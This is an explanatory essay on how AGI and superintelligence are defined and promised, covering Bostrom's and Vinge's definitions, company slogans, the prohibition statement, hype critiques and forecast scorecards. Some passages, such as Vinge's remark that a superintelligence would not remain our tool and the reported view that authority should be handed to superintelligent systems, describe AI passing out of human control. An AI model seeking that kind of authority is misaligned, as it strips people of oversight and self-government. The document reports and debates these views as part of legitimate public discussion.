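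The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge set a less specific threshold but described four ways to reach it. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) predicted that "greater than human intelligence" could come from computers, from large networks together with their users, from very close links between people and machines, or from improving the human brain. Vinge said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He also remarked that someone with a PhD and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test. The comparison therefore depends on whether the people have tools, which Vinge didn't specify.

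In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", including social skills, general wisdom and scientific creativity. He excluded companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they aren't intellects, and they are worse than a single brain in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a conversation with the scientific community.

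In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom changed the wording:

| Definition | Compared with | Margin | Domains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | Any person, however clever | "Far surpass" | All intellectual activities |
| Vinge | Humans | "Greater than" | Not stated |
| Bostrom, 1998 | The best human brains | "Much smarter" | Practically every field |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Humans | "Greatly exceeds" | Virtually all domains of interest |

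The 2014 version no longer mentions the best brains, and the domains must now be "of interest", though Bostrom doesn't explain whose interest counts. In an essay for the website Edge, he used a third wording, "every significant cognitive domain". Benthall calls the 2014 definition "provocative but fuzzy". Bostrom called a similar formulation "quite vague" and tried to improve on it by dividing superintelligence into three forms.

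### Speed, collective and quality superintelligence

A *speed superintelligence* can do everything a human intellect can do, but faster by several orders of magnitude. At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. Bostrom doesn't say which human intellect he means. A very fast copy of an average person seems to qualify, but it might never think of general relativity, so it might not be "much smarter than the best human brains" in physics. Vinge had already separated this kind of "weak superhumanity" from a stronger kind, asking whether a dog's mind run at very high speed would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life.

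A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects that together vastly outperform any existing cognitive system across many general domains. It is compared with humanity's best organisations rather than its best individuals. Bostrom's example is a planet with Earth's technology and a million times its population. In 1998 he didn't count the scientific community as a superintelligence, but under the newer definition a large enough scientific community would qualify. He set the threshold relative to the abilities of the early twenty-first century because, by Stone Age standards, we might already be close to a collective superintelligence.

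Adding more minds may not be enough. In *Superintelligence 5*, a discussion from an online reading group on the book, one participant objected that, by their own count, important scientific advances per scientist fell by a factor of at least a thousand between 1800 and 2000. Another replied that earlier scientists had made the easy discoveries. The count is informal, but if either participant is right, a million times as many scientists would produce much less than a million times as much science.

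A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". Bostrom compares the difference to that between humans and elephants or chimpanzees. This is probably what most people imagine by "superintelligence", but it is the hardest form to measure. The reading group's notes use the example of finding a fact online. Someone working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time, and ten people searching in parallel might be only a bit quicker than one. It isn't clear what it would mean to make the searcher ten times as intelligent.

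Bostrom argues that the three forms are equivalent in the long run, because each could eventually build the others. But in the meantime, they could pass quite different tests. A speed superintelligence would be good at long chains of reasoning, while a collective one would do best on problems it could split into parts.

### Why people confuse AGI with superintelligence

In September 2026, after the release of Astra, Musser reported that the idea of generality seems to have merged with that of superhuman ability, which was also Agüera y Arcas's complaint. Bach's standard for AGI, for example, is a system that learns and reasons "much better than us", which is superhuman even though AGI nominally means human-level ability.

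Like Goertzel, Vinge expected machines to surpass the human level, and he had little doubt that they would do so soon after reaching it. People who expect that to take only a few months have little need for separate terms for AGI and superintelligence. AI systems' uneven abilities across tasks make the terms even harder to distinguish.

Goertzel also told Musser that Astra only does things he could do himself, but faster. If Astra could do everything he can, and do it fast enough, it would be a speed superintelligence by Bostrom's definition. But Goertzel, who thinks it lacks a creative spark, doesn't even consider it AGI. Two people could therefore agree about everything Astra can do, yet one could place it below AGI and the other well above it.

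### One proof and virtually all domains

In November 2026, AI helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. The result more than meets two parts of the usual definition of superintelligence, the comparison with humans and the margin. The comparison is with every mathematician who had attempted the problem in more than 160 years, which is a higher standard than the best living expert, and the margin is wide because all of them had failed.

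The proof provides much less evidence about breadth. It's unclear whether the domain is mathematics or only number theory, and nobody has published a list of domains that would show how many make up "virtually all". Success in mathematics may also be a poor guide to success elsewhere. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, so an AI system can try an enormous number of ideas and find out which ones work. It's harder for the system to check whether its advice about a marriage or a peace treaty is good.

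The proof is still relevant to breadth, because a long mathematical argument requires planning, memory and the ability to notice one's own mistakes, which are useful in other fields. If Benthall is right that only some domains matter for an intelligence explosion, mathematics also matters more than most, because AI research depends on it. Mills (2026) reports in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that breakthroughs in mathematics and reasoning have convinced people inside the companies that superintelligence is imminent. They could be right even if the proof itself is not an example of superintelligence.

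A definition of superintelligence that requires a system to outperform humans in virtually all domains is a poor measure of how much AI has changed. A system could be better than everyone at mathematics, programming and breaking into computers and still not qualify because it was mediocre at negotiating.

### What the companies promise

Companies usually put an adjective in front of "superintelligence". Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to help start Safe Superintelligence, which promised to build nothing else until it had succeeded. By early 2025 investors valued the company at $30 billion, although it had no product. Sutskever explained that by "safe" he meant something like nuclear safety, not the moderation of offensive content. The adjective is meant to distinguish the company from competitors, but the company did not publish a test for "safe" or "superintelligence",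 so nobody can yet check whether the adjective is accurate.

Sutskever later said the company might produce a mind that could learn any job, like a very bright teenager, rather than one that already knew every job. This is closer to Chollet's idea of intelligence as efficient learning than to Bostrom's performance-based definition. When first released, such a system might be worse at accounting than an experienced accountant.

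In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone, which would know its users well and help them achieve their own goals. He contrasted this with the view, which he attributed to others in the industry, that superintelligence should be centrally directed and automate all valuable work. "Personal" therefore describes who would control the system, not how capable it would be. Zuckerberg didn't set a capability threshold for superintelligence or explain what would happen when two people's assistants worked towards opposite goals.

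It is also unclear how long something much cleverer than its owner would remain an assistant. Vinge wrote that a machine of the kind Good described would no more be our tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Intelligence alone doesn't imply this, since a very capable system might still do as it was told, but calling a superintelligence "personal" assumes that someone has found a way to make sure it does.

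Microsoft's term "humanist superintelligence" leaves out some of what "superintelligence" normally means. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, announced in November 2025 that the company would pursue it, meaning very advanced AI that always serves people, stays within limits and tends to specialise in particular problems. One of his examples was "medical superintelligence", and Microsoft has a system that diagnoses difficult published cases more accurately than general physicians do. That could be extremely valuable, but a system that is superhuman only in medicine isn't a superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, just as a chess computer isn't. Suleyman also didn't say how broad a system could become before it stopped being specialised. That boundary is hard to draw in medicine, because a good doctor has to understand patients' work, families and fears.

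In 2023 OpenAI's Altman, Brockman and Sutskever described superintelligence as AI "dramatically more capable than even AGI". They thought AI might exceed experts in most domains within ten years, and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Exceeding experts in most domains doesn't sound dramatically different from OpenAI's definition of AGI, which requires outperforming humans at most economically valuable work. Matching a large corporation's output is a more demanding standard, which Good's definition and Bostrom's early one don't include.

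*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) notes that by early 2025 Altman was talking about "superintelligence in the true sense of the word". The phrase suggests he had noticed people using the term more loosely. He described what such systems might do for science but not how anyone would recognise one.

OpenAI has also used the concept of superintelligence to argue about regulation. *AI progress and recommendations* contrasts two schools of thought. One treats AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, to which society can adapt with ordinary policies. The other concerns superintelligence. OpenAI places AI at roughly today's level of capability in the first category, and concludes that most developers and nearly all uses should face minimal extra regulation. There may be good reasons for that conclusion, but it depends heavily on where the boundary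 lies, and OpenAI would benefit from setting it high.

### Doubt as a political tool

Companies can gain from doubts about superintelligence as well as from promises of it. Seth Baum, a researcher on catastrophic risks, examined this in *Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool* (2018). He distinguished doubts about whether anyone will build superintelligence, whether it would be catastrophic, and whether it deserves attention now. Most of the scepticism he found seemed to be honest intellectual debate, but he expected it to become more political because AI companies might one day have large profits to protect from regulation.

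Tobacco, industrial chemical and fossil fuel companies promoted doubt about well-supported findings to delay regulation, often without having to prove anything themselves. Baum thought the same method would work even better with superintelligence, because the subject is inherently uncertain and has many sincere sceptics whom a company could quote or fund.

He was right about the motive, but AI companies turned out to also have a strong motive to talk up superintelligence. To raise money, Safe Superintelligence needed investors to believe that superintelligence was possible. OpenAI's two schools of thought let it tell investors that superintelligence is coming and tell regulators that today's AI is normal technology. These messages are consistent if superintelligence is a separate thing that hasn't arrived yet, but they are harder to reconcile if today's systems are gradually turning into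 it.

The history of tobacco suggests warning signs to look for, such as undisclosed funding, but it doesn't show that any particular sceptic is wrong. Scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused cancer when the industry disputed it, whereas in 2018 nobody could run a comparable study of superintelligence. Readers can easily judge Benthall's scepticism without knowing his motives. He argues that a program can't keep getting better at prediction just by rewriting itself, because it will eventually need more data and faster hardware, though he admits that this isn't decisive. Readers can judge believers' arguments in the same way. *AI 2027* calls it tempting to dismiss the companies' talk of superintelligence as hype, and answers with a scenario that other people can criticise in detail.

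### The call for a prohibition

Good began his 1965 paper by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Sixty years later, many leading AI researchers wanted to stop anyone from building one. On 22 October 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, released the *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that developers will do so "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports its development.

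A note alongside the statement describes superintelligence as AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Good's definition and stricter than Bostrom's 2014 wording, which doesn't refer to *all* humans. The note also says that innovative AI tools may bring health and prosperity. The high threshold has a political advantage because people who like today's AI can sign the statement without giving it up.

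The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning; Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Donald Trump; Susan Rice, a former national security adviser to Barack Obama; Prince Harry; and some employees of the leading AI companies. The Future of Life Institute later counted almost 65,000 signatures.

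News reports on the proposed ban described superintelligence differently. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) described it as AI that is "vastly more capable than humans", while AFP's *Celebrities, AI giants urge end to superintelligence quest* (2025) described it as AI "capable of outsmarting humans". AFP's description also fits a chess program, so someone who read only that article might have thought the signatories wanted to end much of the AI industry. The number of signatures is therefore good evidence of widespread alarm but weaker evidence of support for any particular capability threshold.

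Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, objected that the statement was too vague for anyone to turn into policy. Under the statement's definition, a company could deny that it was building superintelligence by pointing to one cognitive task that its system does badly. The conditions for ending the prohibition are also vague, since the statement doesn't specify who would measure the scientific consensus or how strong public support would have to be.

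A public statement isn't a law, though, and campaigners often agree on an aim before lawyers work out the details. A more serious difficulty is that a prohibition on *development* has to apply before the system exists. Regulators would need to decide which unfinished systems were on course to outperform all humans, and the definition doesn't help with that.

Vinge had raised another objection in 1993, that advances in automation bring such economic and military advantages that forbidding them only ensures someone else gets them first. This is a reason to prefer an international agreement to a national ban, but it doesn't show that an agreement is impossible. Being first is also worth much less to a government that expects to lose control of what it builds.

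### Who should make the decisions

Thirteen months after the statement, AI leaders were arguing about what people should do if superintelligence worked well. On 25 November 2026, Mills reported that some Anthropic employees had come to believe that humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. Proponents compare this to self-driving cars, saying that once the cars are clearly safer than human drivers, it makes sense for people to drive much less.

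Mills linked this view to Amodei, who had said in February that "we really want to turn it over" to AI in life-critical cases. In a 2024 essay, Amodei also imagined an economy in which AI systems distribute resources based on what they think makes sense to reward in humans. But he presented this as only one possibility, and he said elsewhere that in many cases people should stay in charge even if they made worse decisions.

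Leaders of other companies had already spoken against the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Altman called a gradual handover of society's future a "terrible idea", according to *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026). Ball was partly describing other people's expectations. He told Mills that the view is extremely common in AI safety circles, but that those who hold it don't always think the outcome would be good. Elon Musk's prediction that people will become like pet Labradors isn't clearly a recommendation either.

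Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. He distinguished letting AI govern society, which he opposes, from letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. Axios stood by its report. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* (2026) noted that he hadn't addressed his earlier remarks.

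His distinction is useful, and it makes the self-driving car a poor argument for a general handover, because a passenger who lets the car steer still chooses where to go. But some decisions don't fit clearly on either side. Allocating hospital beds is a task, but it also involves deciding whose life has priority. An AI system that distributed a whole country's income, as in the 2024 essay, would surely be governing, even if it took its values from people.

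Amodei also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him as saying that they repeat slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. *Amodei says he does not want to 'surrender human free will'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Suleyman agreed. Amodei had commercial interests too, since Anthropic had gone public only a week earlier. Some AI leaders also feared that talk of handing over decisions was adding to the public backlash against the industry, which gives them a reason to defend human control in public, whatever they expect to happen.

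The definition of superintelligence affects how persuasive the case for handing government over to one seems. Bostrom's 1998 definition includes "general wisdom", and it is hard to object to wiser decisions. His 2014 book separated wisdom from intelligence, and described a hypothetical organisation that could master most kinds of business and technology but still destroy itself by getting a few important things wrong. Evidence that a system can prove theorems or cure diseases doesn't show that it has the wisdom to run a country. Even if the system had that wisdom, people might reasonably want to govern themselves, just as they don't usually let the cleverest person in the country choose the government.

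## How the promise of AGI attracts money and authority

Companies trying to build AGI need a lot of money before they have much to sell, so they raise it by describing what AGI will do. A company or one of its backers promises AGI, and investors and researchers commit themselves because of that promise. Other people then treat their commitment as evidence that AGI is coming. When a deadline passes or a product appears, the company renews the promise, sometimes under a new name, and the process repeats.

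Stargate, a $500 billion plan to build data centres for OpenAI, went through this cycle in under two years. Masayoshi Son, head of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, helped launch it at a press conference with President Trump in January 2025. "AGI is coming very, very soon," he said (quoted in Hanna and Bender, 2025, *The Myth of AGI*). He added that AGI wasn't the goal because superintelligence would come after it, so he was promising superintelligence before anyone had built AGI.

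In April 2025 SoftBank led a funding round of up to $40 billion that valued OpenAI at $300 billion. According to *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025), this was the largest round a private technology start-up had ever raised, and its explicit purpose was to fund AGI research. OpenAI then trained Astra at Stargate's site in Texas, according to a report that Siegler quotes. Brockman welcomed reporters to the AGI era at the briefing on Astra.

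SoftBank's money helped OpenAI persuade outsiders that it could build AGI, and it helped pay for chips. Outsiders can't inspect a system that doesn't exist yet, but they can see that a large investor has staked billions on it. That is good evidence if SoftBank examined OpenAI's research and judged it independently. It is much weaker evidence if SoftBank relied on the same promise as everyone else, because investors who copy each other add no independent judgement. The chips made the promise of AGI more likely to come true even if investors had poor reasons for believing it.

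Heavy spending on AI doesn't always achieve its aims. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, gives the example of the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s. The US government spent $1 billion on the program in the hope of general advances in AI, but it failed by its own standards.

A promise of AGI can also help a company that is about to sell shares to the public. On 30 August 2026 the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 (2026) argued in *奥特曼最后一战！4个月后，交付AGI* ("Altman's last battle: AGI delivered in four months") that Altman had to invoke AGI before OpenAI's stock-market listing in 2027, or he would face a rival that had listed first, was worth twice as much and made a profit. Brockman announced the AGI era four days later. The timing fits both this guess about Altman's motives and the simpler explanation that OpenAI had just finished a very capable model.

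### Two essays about the future

Barkett looks closely at how company leaders make the promise. Altman's essay *The Intelligence Age* came out in September 2024 and runs to about 1,000 words. Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* followed in October and is ten times as long. Altman writes like a prophet and Amodei like a scientist, in Barkett's view, but both make the same four rhetorical moves:

- **Self-exemption.** The writer rejects the role of prophet and then prophesies. Amodei is "turned off" by AI leaders who talk as if they were leading their people to salvation. He goes on to predict cures for most diseases and a doubling of the human lifespan.
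- **Teleological naturalization.** The writer presents AGI as the next stage of history, not as something that particular people chose to build. Altman lists the Stone Age, the Agricultural Age and the Industrial Age, and describes a path from there to the Intelligence Age. He sums up decades of research and investment as "deep learning worked".
- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The writer admits a risk and immediately plays it down. Altman grants that AI will change jobs, but says that nobody today wishes they were a lamplighter.
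- **Implicit indispensability.** The writer describes a future that depends on companies like his own, without discussing their competitors or revenue. Amodei mentions Anthropic only twice.

Barkett argues that competing companies would normally want to sound different. The similarity of the essays suggests that the moves come at least partly from the companies' position. They are building something with enormous consequences under few established rules, and need the public to accept their authority to do it.

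Two essays can't establish this. Barkett acknowledges that the leaders may have imitated each other, or that both may have wanted to raise confidence in the whole industry. No other company was in quite the same position, so Barkett had nothing to compare the pair with. Barkett also read the essays alone, and a second reader might have found a different number of moves. The study has no evidence on how audiences reacted.

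Some of the rhetorical moves Barkett identifies are hard to avoid. Barkett treats Amodei's near silence about Anthropic as a sign of self-importance, but critics could have accused Amodei of advertising if he had written about the company at length. Anyone who expects a technology to do more good than harm will mention its risks and then explain why the benefits outweigh them.

Barkett says that self-exemption differs from ordinary hedging because it doesn't make the later claims more modest. But Amodei seems to have done some ordinary hedging as well. He lists five limits on what intelligence can achieve, such as the speed of the physical world and a lack of data, and Barkett accepts that this is a real attempt to set bounds. Amodei's main guess is that AI could speed up biology at least tenfold, although he is open to a much larger figure.

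A larger study supports part of Barkett's account. In *Creating certainty where there is none*, Garibay-Petersen, Lorimer and Menzat (2025) read 31 texts about AI, most from the year after ChatGPT's release. They classed 13 as enthusiastic, 10 as catastrophist, 5 as critical and 3 as mixed. Enthusiasts and catastrophists both described AI as an unprecedented, accelerating force, and both concluded that people had to act at once. Both also tended to write about "humanity" as a whole, which hides that some people will gain much more than others.

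This sample was hand-picked too, but it includes people with no AI company to promote, such as Yudkowsky. If they write similarly, the position of OpenAI and Anthropic can't be the whole explanation.

### Promises too distant to check

Belsunces Gonçalves argues that AGI attracts "deep hype", in which promoters promise that it will transform civilisation at some undefined time, so hardly anyone can check the promise now. Ordinary hype is about a product, which soon either works or disappoints its buyers. Promoters of a narrowly defined technology such as insulin have little room to explain away a failure, but promoters of AGI can change what they say it is for, or when it will come, and still keep people's attention.

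Venture capitalists fund companies that make no profit yet, in the hope of very rapid growth later. Belsunces Gonçalves says these investors explicitly encourage founders to overpromise, and that a vague goal lets different investors imagine different ways of making money from it.

The paper lists nine uncertainties that keep the hype going. Four concern AGI itself and five concern its consequences:

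| Uncertainty | What remains open | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conceptual | What AGI is | Most papers on AGI don't define "general purpose" |
| Application | What people would use it for | Hassabis hopes it will cure terrible diseases and help people colonise the galaxy |
| Temporal | When it will arrive | In 2024 Altman expected superintelligence in "a few thousand days" |
| Value | How it will make money | OpenAI began as a nonprofit for which revenue was not a priority |
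| Governance | Who should control it | In 2023 Altman warned US senators of its dangers, while the psychologist Gary Marcus told them it wasn't close |
| Economic | Who will gain and who will lose | Altman expects many goods to become far cheaper, while others expect more inequality |
| Geopolitical | Which country will lead | Military analysts compare AGI to nuclear technology |
| Existential | Whether people will survive | Goertzel hopes to upload human minds, while Yudkowsky fears extinction |
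| Ethical | Whether it is right to go ahead | Andreessen calls deaths that a delayed AI could have prevented "a form of murder" |

The idea of deep hype fits some of these claims much better than others. Nobody can check today whether AGI will help people colonise the galaxy. But many of the paper's examples of temporal uncertainty are forecasts with a specific timeframe. In 2011 Legg gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2028, and in 2025 Hassabis expected it to begin arriving in 2030. Altman told Bloomberg in 2025 that AGI would probably arrive during Trump's presidency, according to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*. The public can see whether AGI arrives as forecast within a few years of each prediction, or within two decades in Legg's case.

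Belsunces Gonçalves also says that forecasts often shift to suit funding cycles. The paper doesn't compare the dates of forecasts with the dates of funding rounds, which could test this claim.

A bigger problem is that the paper calls AGI a "sociotechnical fiction", something imaginary that people treat as a technical fact. It bases this partly on the claim that AGI isn't technically feasible. Many researchers agreed in 2025. Since then, companies have built systems that can handle an enormous range of tasks, and even people who deny that Astra is AGI would find it hard to call the idea a fiction.

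### Who loses authority

Political critics focus more on what people use the promise of AGI to justify than on whether it is true. The AI Now Institute calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". It gives the example of Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, who dismissed worries about data centres' energy use on the grounds that people were not going to organise themselves to solve climate change and AGI offered the best chance of solving it. By this reasoning, almost any harm done now is acceptable if it helps bring AGI closer.

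AI Now also argues that talk of AGI shifts authority from people who know a field to people who know AI. Nurses have had to fight for a say in how hospitals use AI, although they understand patient care better than programmers do. If everyone expects AGI to transform medicine, nurses look like people who will have to adapt rather than experts managers should consult.

The sociologist Alex Hanna and the linguist Emily Bender describe AGI as a vague term that helps technology executives avoid accountability while they collect private investment and public money. They also call it a cover for abandoning the social contract. For example, they regard Altman's suggestion of giving everyone a share of AI computing power as a poor substitute for meeting people's needs. They say promises of AGI helped motivate Stargate and a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, which the US House of Representatives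 passed in 2025.

The critics show that people use AGI to defend policies, but not that doing so changes many minds. AI companies had an ordinary reason to want the ban on state AI regulation, since complying with one set of rules is cheaper than complying with fifty. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill, so appeals to AGI evidently didn't override other arguments.

The promise of AGI can also turn people against the companies that make it. The people who signed the *Statement on Superintelligence* took the companies' ambitions seriously, and they called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence because they wanted the public to have more authority over AI. AI Now says that warnings of catastrophe help the industry by making AI look powerful, though this may be true only of their effect on some investors.

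In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev (2025) argue that some critical scholars are fatalistic in a different way, because they think AI's harms are so deeply rooted that regulation is futile. However, the critical text Oldenburg and Papyshev analysed is a poor example, because it says communities can refuse harmful systems. It comes from the Distributed AI Research Institute, where Hanna works. They analysed only one text from each of three camps, so they can't say how common the fatalism is.

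The critics have underestimated AI's abilities. In 2025 AI Now endorsed the view that AI can't create anything and can only compress or remix what people have already made. Hanna and Bender described chatbots as programs good only at predicting words. AI has since solved mathematical problems that everyone who had tried them had failed to solve.

### How the forecasts turned out

The usual reply to people who complain of hype is that many of the promises have come true, some of them early. In October 2026 the writer Benjamin Todd checked 18 months of forecasts against what had happened. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that most people had expected too little:

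| Forecast | Expected | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath (Todd) | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Best score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test (Todd) | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time (most forecasters) | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic (superforecasters) | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
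| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics (AI researchers) | About 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had been more optimistic than most people on both tests. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but still expected slower progress than occurred. The last row comes from a survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024.

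Company leaders were mostly slightly too optimistic. Todd suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a listener should have expected it in six to eighteen months.

It was reasonable at the time to distrust the leaders' statements. In the comments on Todd's 2025 article *The case for AGI by 2030*, one reader suggested treating them as "a weak data point" because of the leaders' incentives, and relying on independent experts and forecasters instead. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reported that the vast majority of its participants' forecasts fell far short of the leaders' warnings about superintelligence. Its median expert gave AI a 60% chance of solving, or substantially helping to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems by 2040. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel had raised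 its expectations of AI's impact by spring 2026.

The reader was right about the incentives, but the leaders also knew things that outsiders didn't. They had seen their companies' unreleased models and knew how much computing power they were about to buy.

The *AI 2027* scenario, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, predicted faster progress than occurred. Todd estimates that progress was 70–90% as fast as the scenario predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated about 65% on numerical measures, which they later revised to about 75%.

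AI leaders' predictions also look less accurate when they are held to strict deadlines. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 12 of the most prominent public predictions about AI. It had settled five by August 2026, and four of those had missed their dates. Musk had predicted that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, Amodei that it would write 90% of code by then, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The fourth miss was Geoffrey Hinton's much older prediction that AI would replace radiologists. The one correct prediction was that AI would achieve a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

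Both scorings can be right. A prediction that comes true six months late counts as a miss in the ledger, but Todd treats it as nearly right. Someone deciding this year whether to train as a radiologist should care about the date, while a government planning for the next decade should care more that the predictions were only slightly early.

Todd's results mostly concern test scores and revenue, rather than promised benefits such as cures for disease or the end of poverty. Like most forecasters, Todd expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now, and there haven't been any.

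### Being right and being in charge

The promise of AGI attracts money. Musser writes that the term has steered trillions of dollars in investment. The claim that companies were exaggerating what AI would soon be able to do has mostly proved wrong, but an accurate promise can attract investment as well as a false one.

The promise of AGI probably matters less to investors than it used to. OpenAI's backers in 2015 had little else to go on, but an investor in 2026 could look at tens of billions of dollars in sales. Much of the recent investment might have gone to the same companies even if nobody had ever used the term AGI.

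The critics' objection to the companies' authority doesn't depend on the forecasts being wrong. Suppose an engineer correctly predicts that a dam will supply a city with electricity. That is a good reason to believe the engineer's next prediction about electricity, but the people who live in the valley should still have a say in whether to flood it. Similarly, Altman and Amodei have shown that they are worth listening to about what AI will be able to do, but this doesn't give them any special right to decide who should bear the burdens or how much risk is acceptable.

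The accuracy of AGI forecasts still matters to how people should make these decisions. Garibay-Petersen and colleagues argue that claims of urgency leave less room for democratic debate. They base this partly on the view that forecasters such as Altman, who expected AGI in four or five years, relied on anecdotes instead of sound research. If such forecasts are roughly right, some decisions are urgent, and a long public consultation may end after the important choices have been made. But urgent decisions can still be democratic. For example, a parliament can pass an emergency law within days and give it an expiry date.

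Barkett wants public forums that treat each company's plans as choices and make the companies appear openly as businesses with their own interests. A stock-market listing does some of this by requiring a company, as it now requires Anthropic, to tell investors how it makes money and what might go wrong. But shareholders mostly ask about their returns, and people who live beside a new data centre need somewhere else to raise their objections.

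### New names for the goal

Some of the people who benefited most from the term AGI now avoid it or play it down. *OpenAI Declares the AGI Era* (Hermes, 2026) reports that Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined term" a few days before Brockman welcomed the AGI era. Brockman told reporters that AGI was a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and no longer triggered anything in a contract.

A company might want some distance from the term "AGI" because researchers disagree about what it means and because it raises expectations that no product can meet. Siegler complains that the announcement makes it seem as if the whole world will change overnight, when his computer still can't arrange his mother's journey home from the airport. He thinks such declarations will also feed the backlash against AI. A company that calls AGI vague can take credit for reaching it and still have an answer for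 anyone who is disappointed.

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei writes about "powerful AI" rather than AGI, partly to avoid "sci-fi baggage". He thinks this baggage brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable and makes people take the subject less seriously. Barkett objects that the new term changes how the predictions are presented but leaves them just as radical.

But Anthropic attached a definition and a date to its new label. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes advice to the US government from March 2025, in which the company predicted that powerful AI would emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. Such a system would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, including biology, computer science, mathematics and engineering. Three of those four disciplines have no Nobel Prize, but the definition still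 identifies a group of people to compare the system with, and the deadline is now only months away. Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, doubted the prediction but could say what would count against it.

Altman's "Intelligence Age" has no such test, and neither do most companies' versions of "superintelligence". A company that replaces AGI with one of these labels can repeat the promise without explaining what happened to the earlier one. Siegler considers another label, recursive self-improvement, arguably far more important than AGI. It means AI that helps build better AI, and parts of it are measurable. For example, OpenAI has said that Astra was its first released model for which earlier models played a significant role in supervising the training.

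### The promise in China

Chinese officials usually use the term *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which can mean either "artificial general intelligence" or "general-purpose AI". In April 2023 the Politburo, the Communist Party's top decision-making body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. Foreign readers could take this as a commitment to build AGI or as support for products like ChatGPT. A translator who always writes "AGI" may therefore make the Chinese government's aims seem closer to OpenAI's than they are.

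Eddie Wu, chief executive of the Chinese technology company Alibaba, said in September 2025 that AGI was only a starting point and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Masayoshi Son had said almost the same thing at the launch of Stargate.

Governments also make promises about AI in general. Oldenburg and Papyshev summarise a 2022 study in which Jascha Bareis and Christian Katzenbach compared policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive and concluded that the state had to lead, but their cultural, political and economic aims differed. Bareis and Katzenbach also described a "lock-in" effect, in which governments need returns on their investments in AI and need to keep the promises they have made.

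These findings weaken Barkett's explanation of why Altman and Amodei present AGI as the next stage of history. Officials in Beijing and Berlin were writing about AI in much the same way before either essay appeared, and they don't run AI companies. People may write like this whenever they want support for an expensive technology.

The promise of AGI probably brings companies less authority in China than in the United States. Wu can use it to attract investors, but the Communist Party claims for itself the right to decide the country's future. An American executive who describes the future of civilisation has no comparable rival for that role, although voters and Congress could take back more of it.

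## AGI in contracts and law

Company leaders can promise AGI without defining it exactly, but lawyers need a way to tell when it has arrived if payments or legal duties depend on it. OpenAI and Microsoft had a condition that depended on AGI in their agreements for almost seven years before they dropped it. Legislators have mostly avoided the problem by regulating AI models according to the computing power used to train them.

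### A licence that ended at AGI

When Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft and keep whatever came later. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, follows this condition through the companies' later announcements. It changed a good deal:

| Terms | Who could declare AGI | Who could check | What Microsoft would have lost |
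|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | OpenAI's nonprofit board | Probably only a court | Rights to any technology after AGI |
| 2023, as reported | The board, once systems could earn about $100 billion | Probably only a court | The same |
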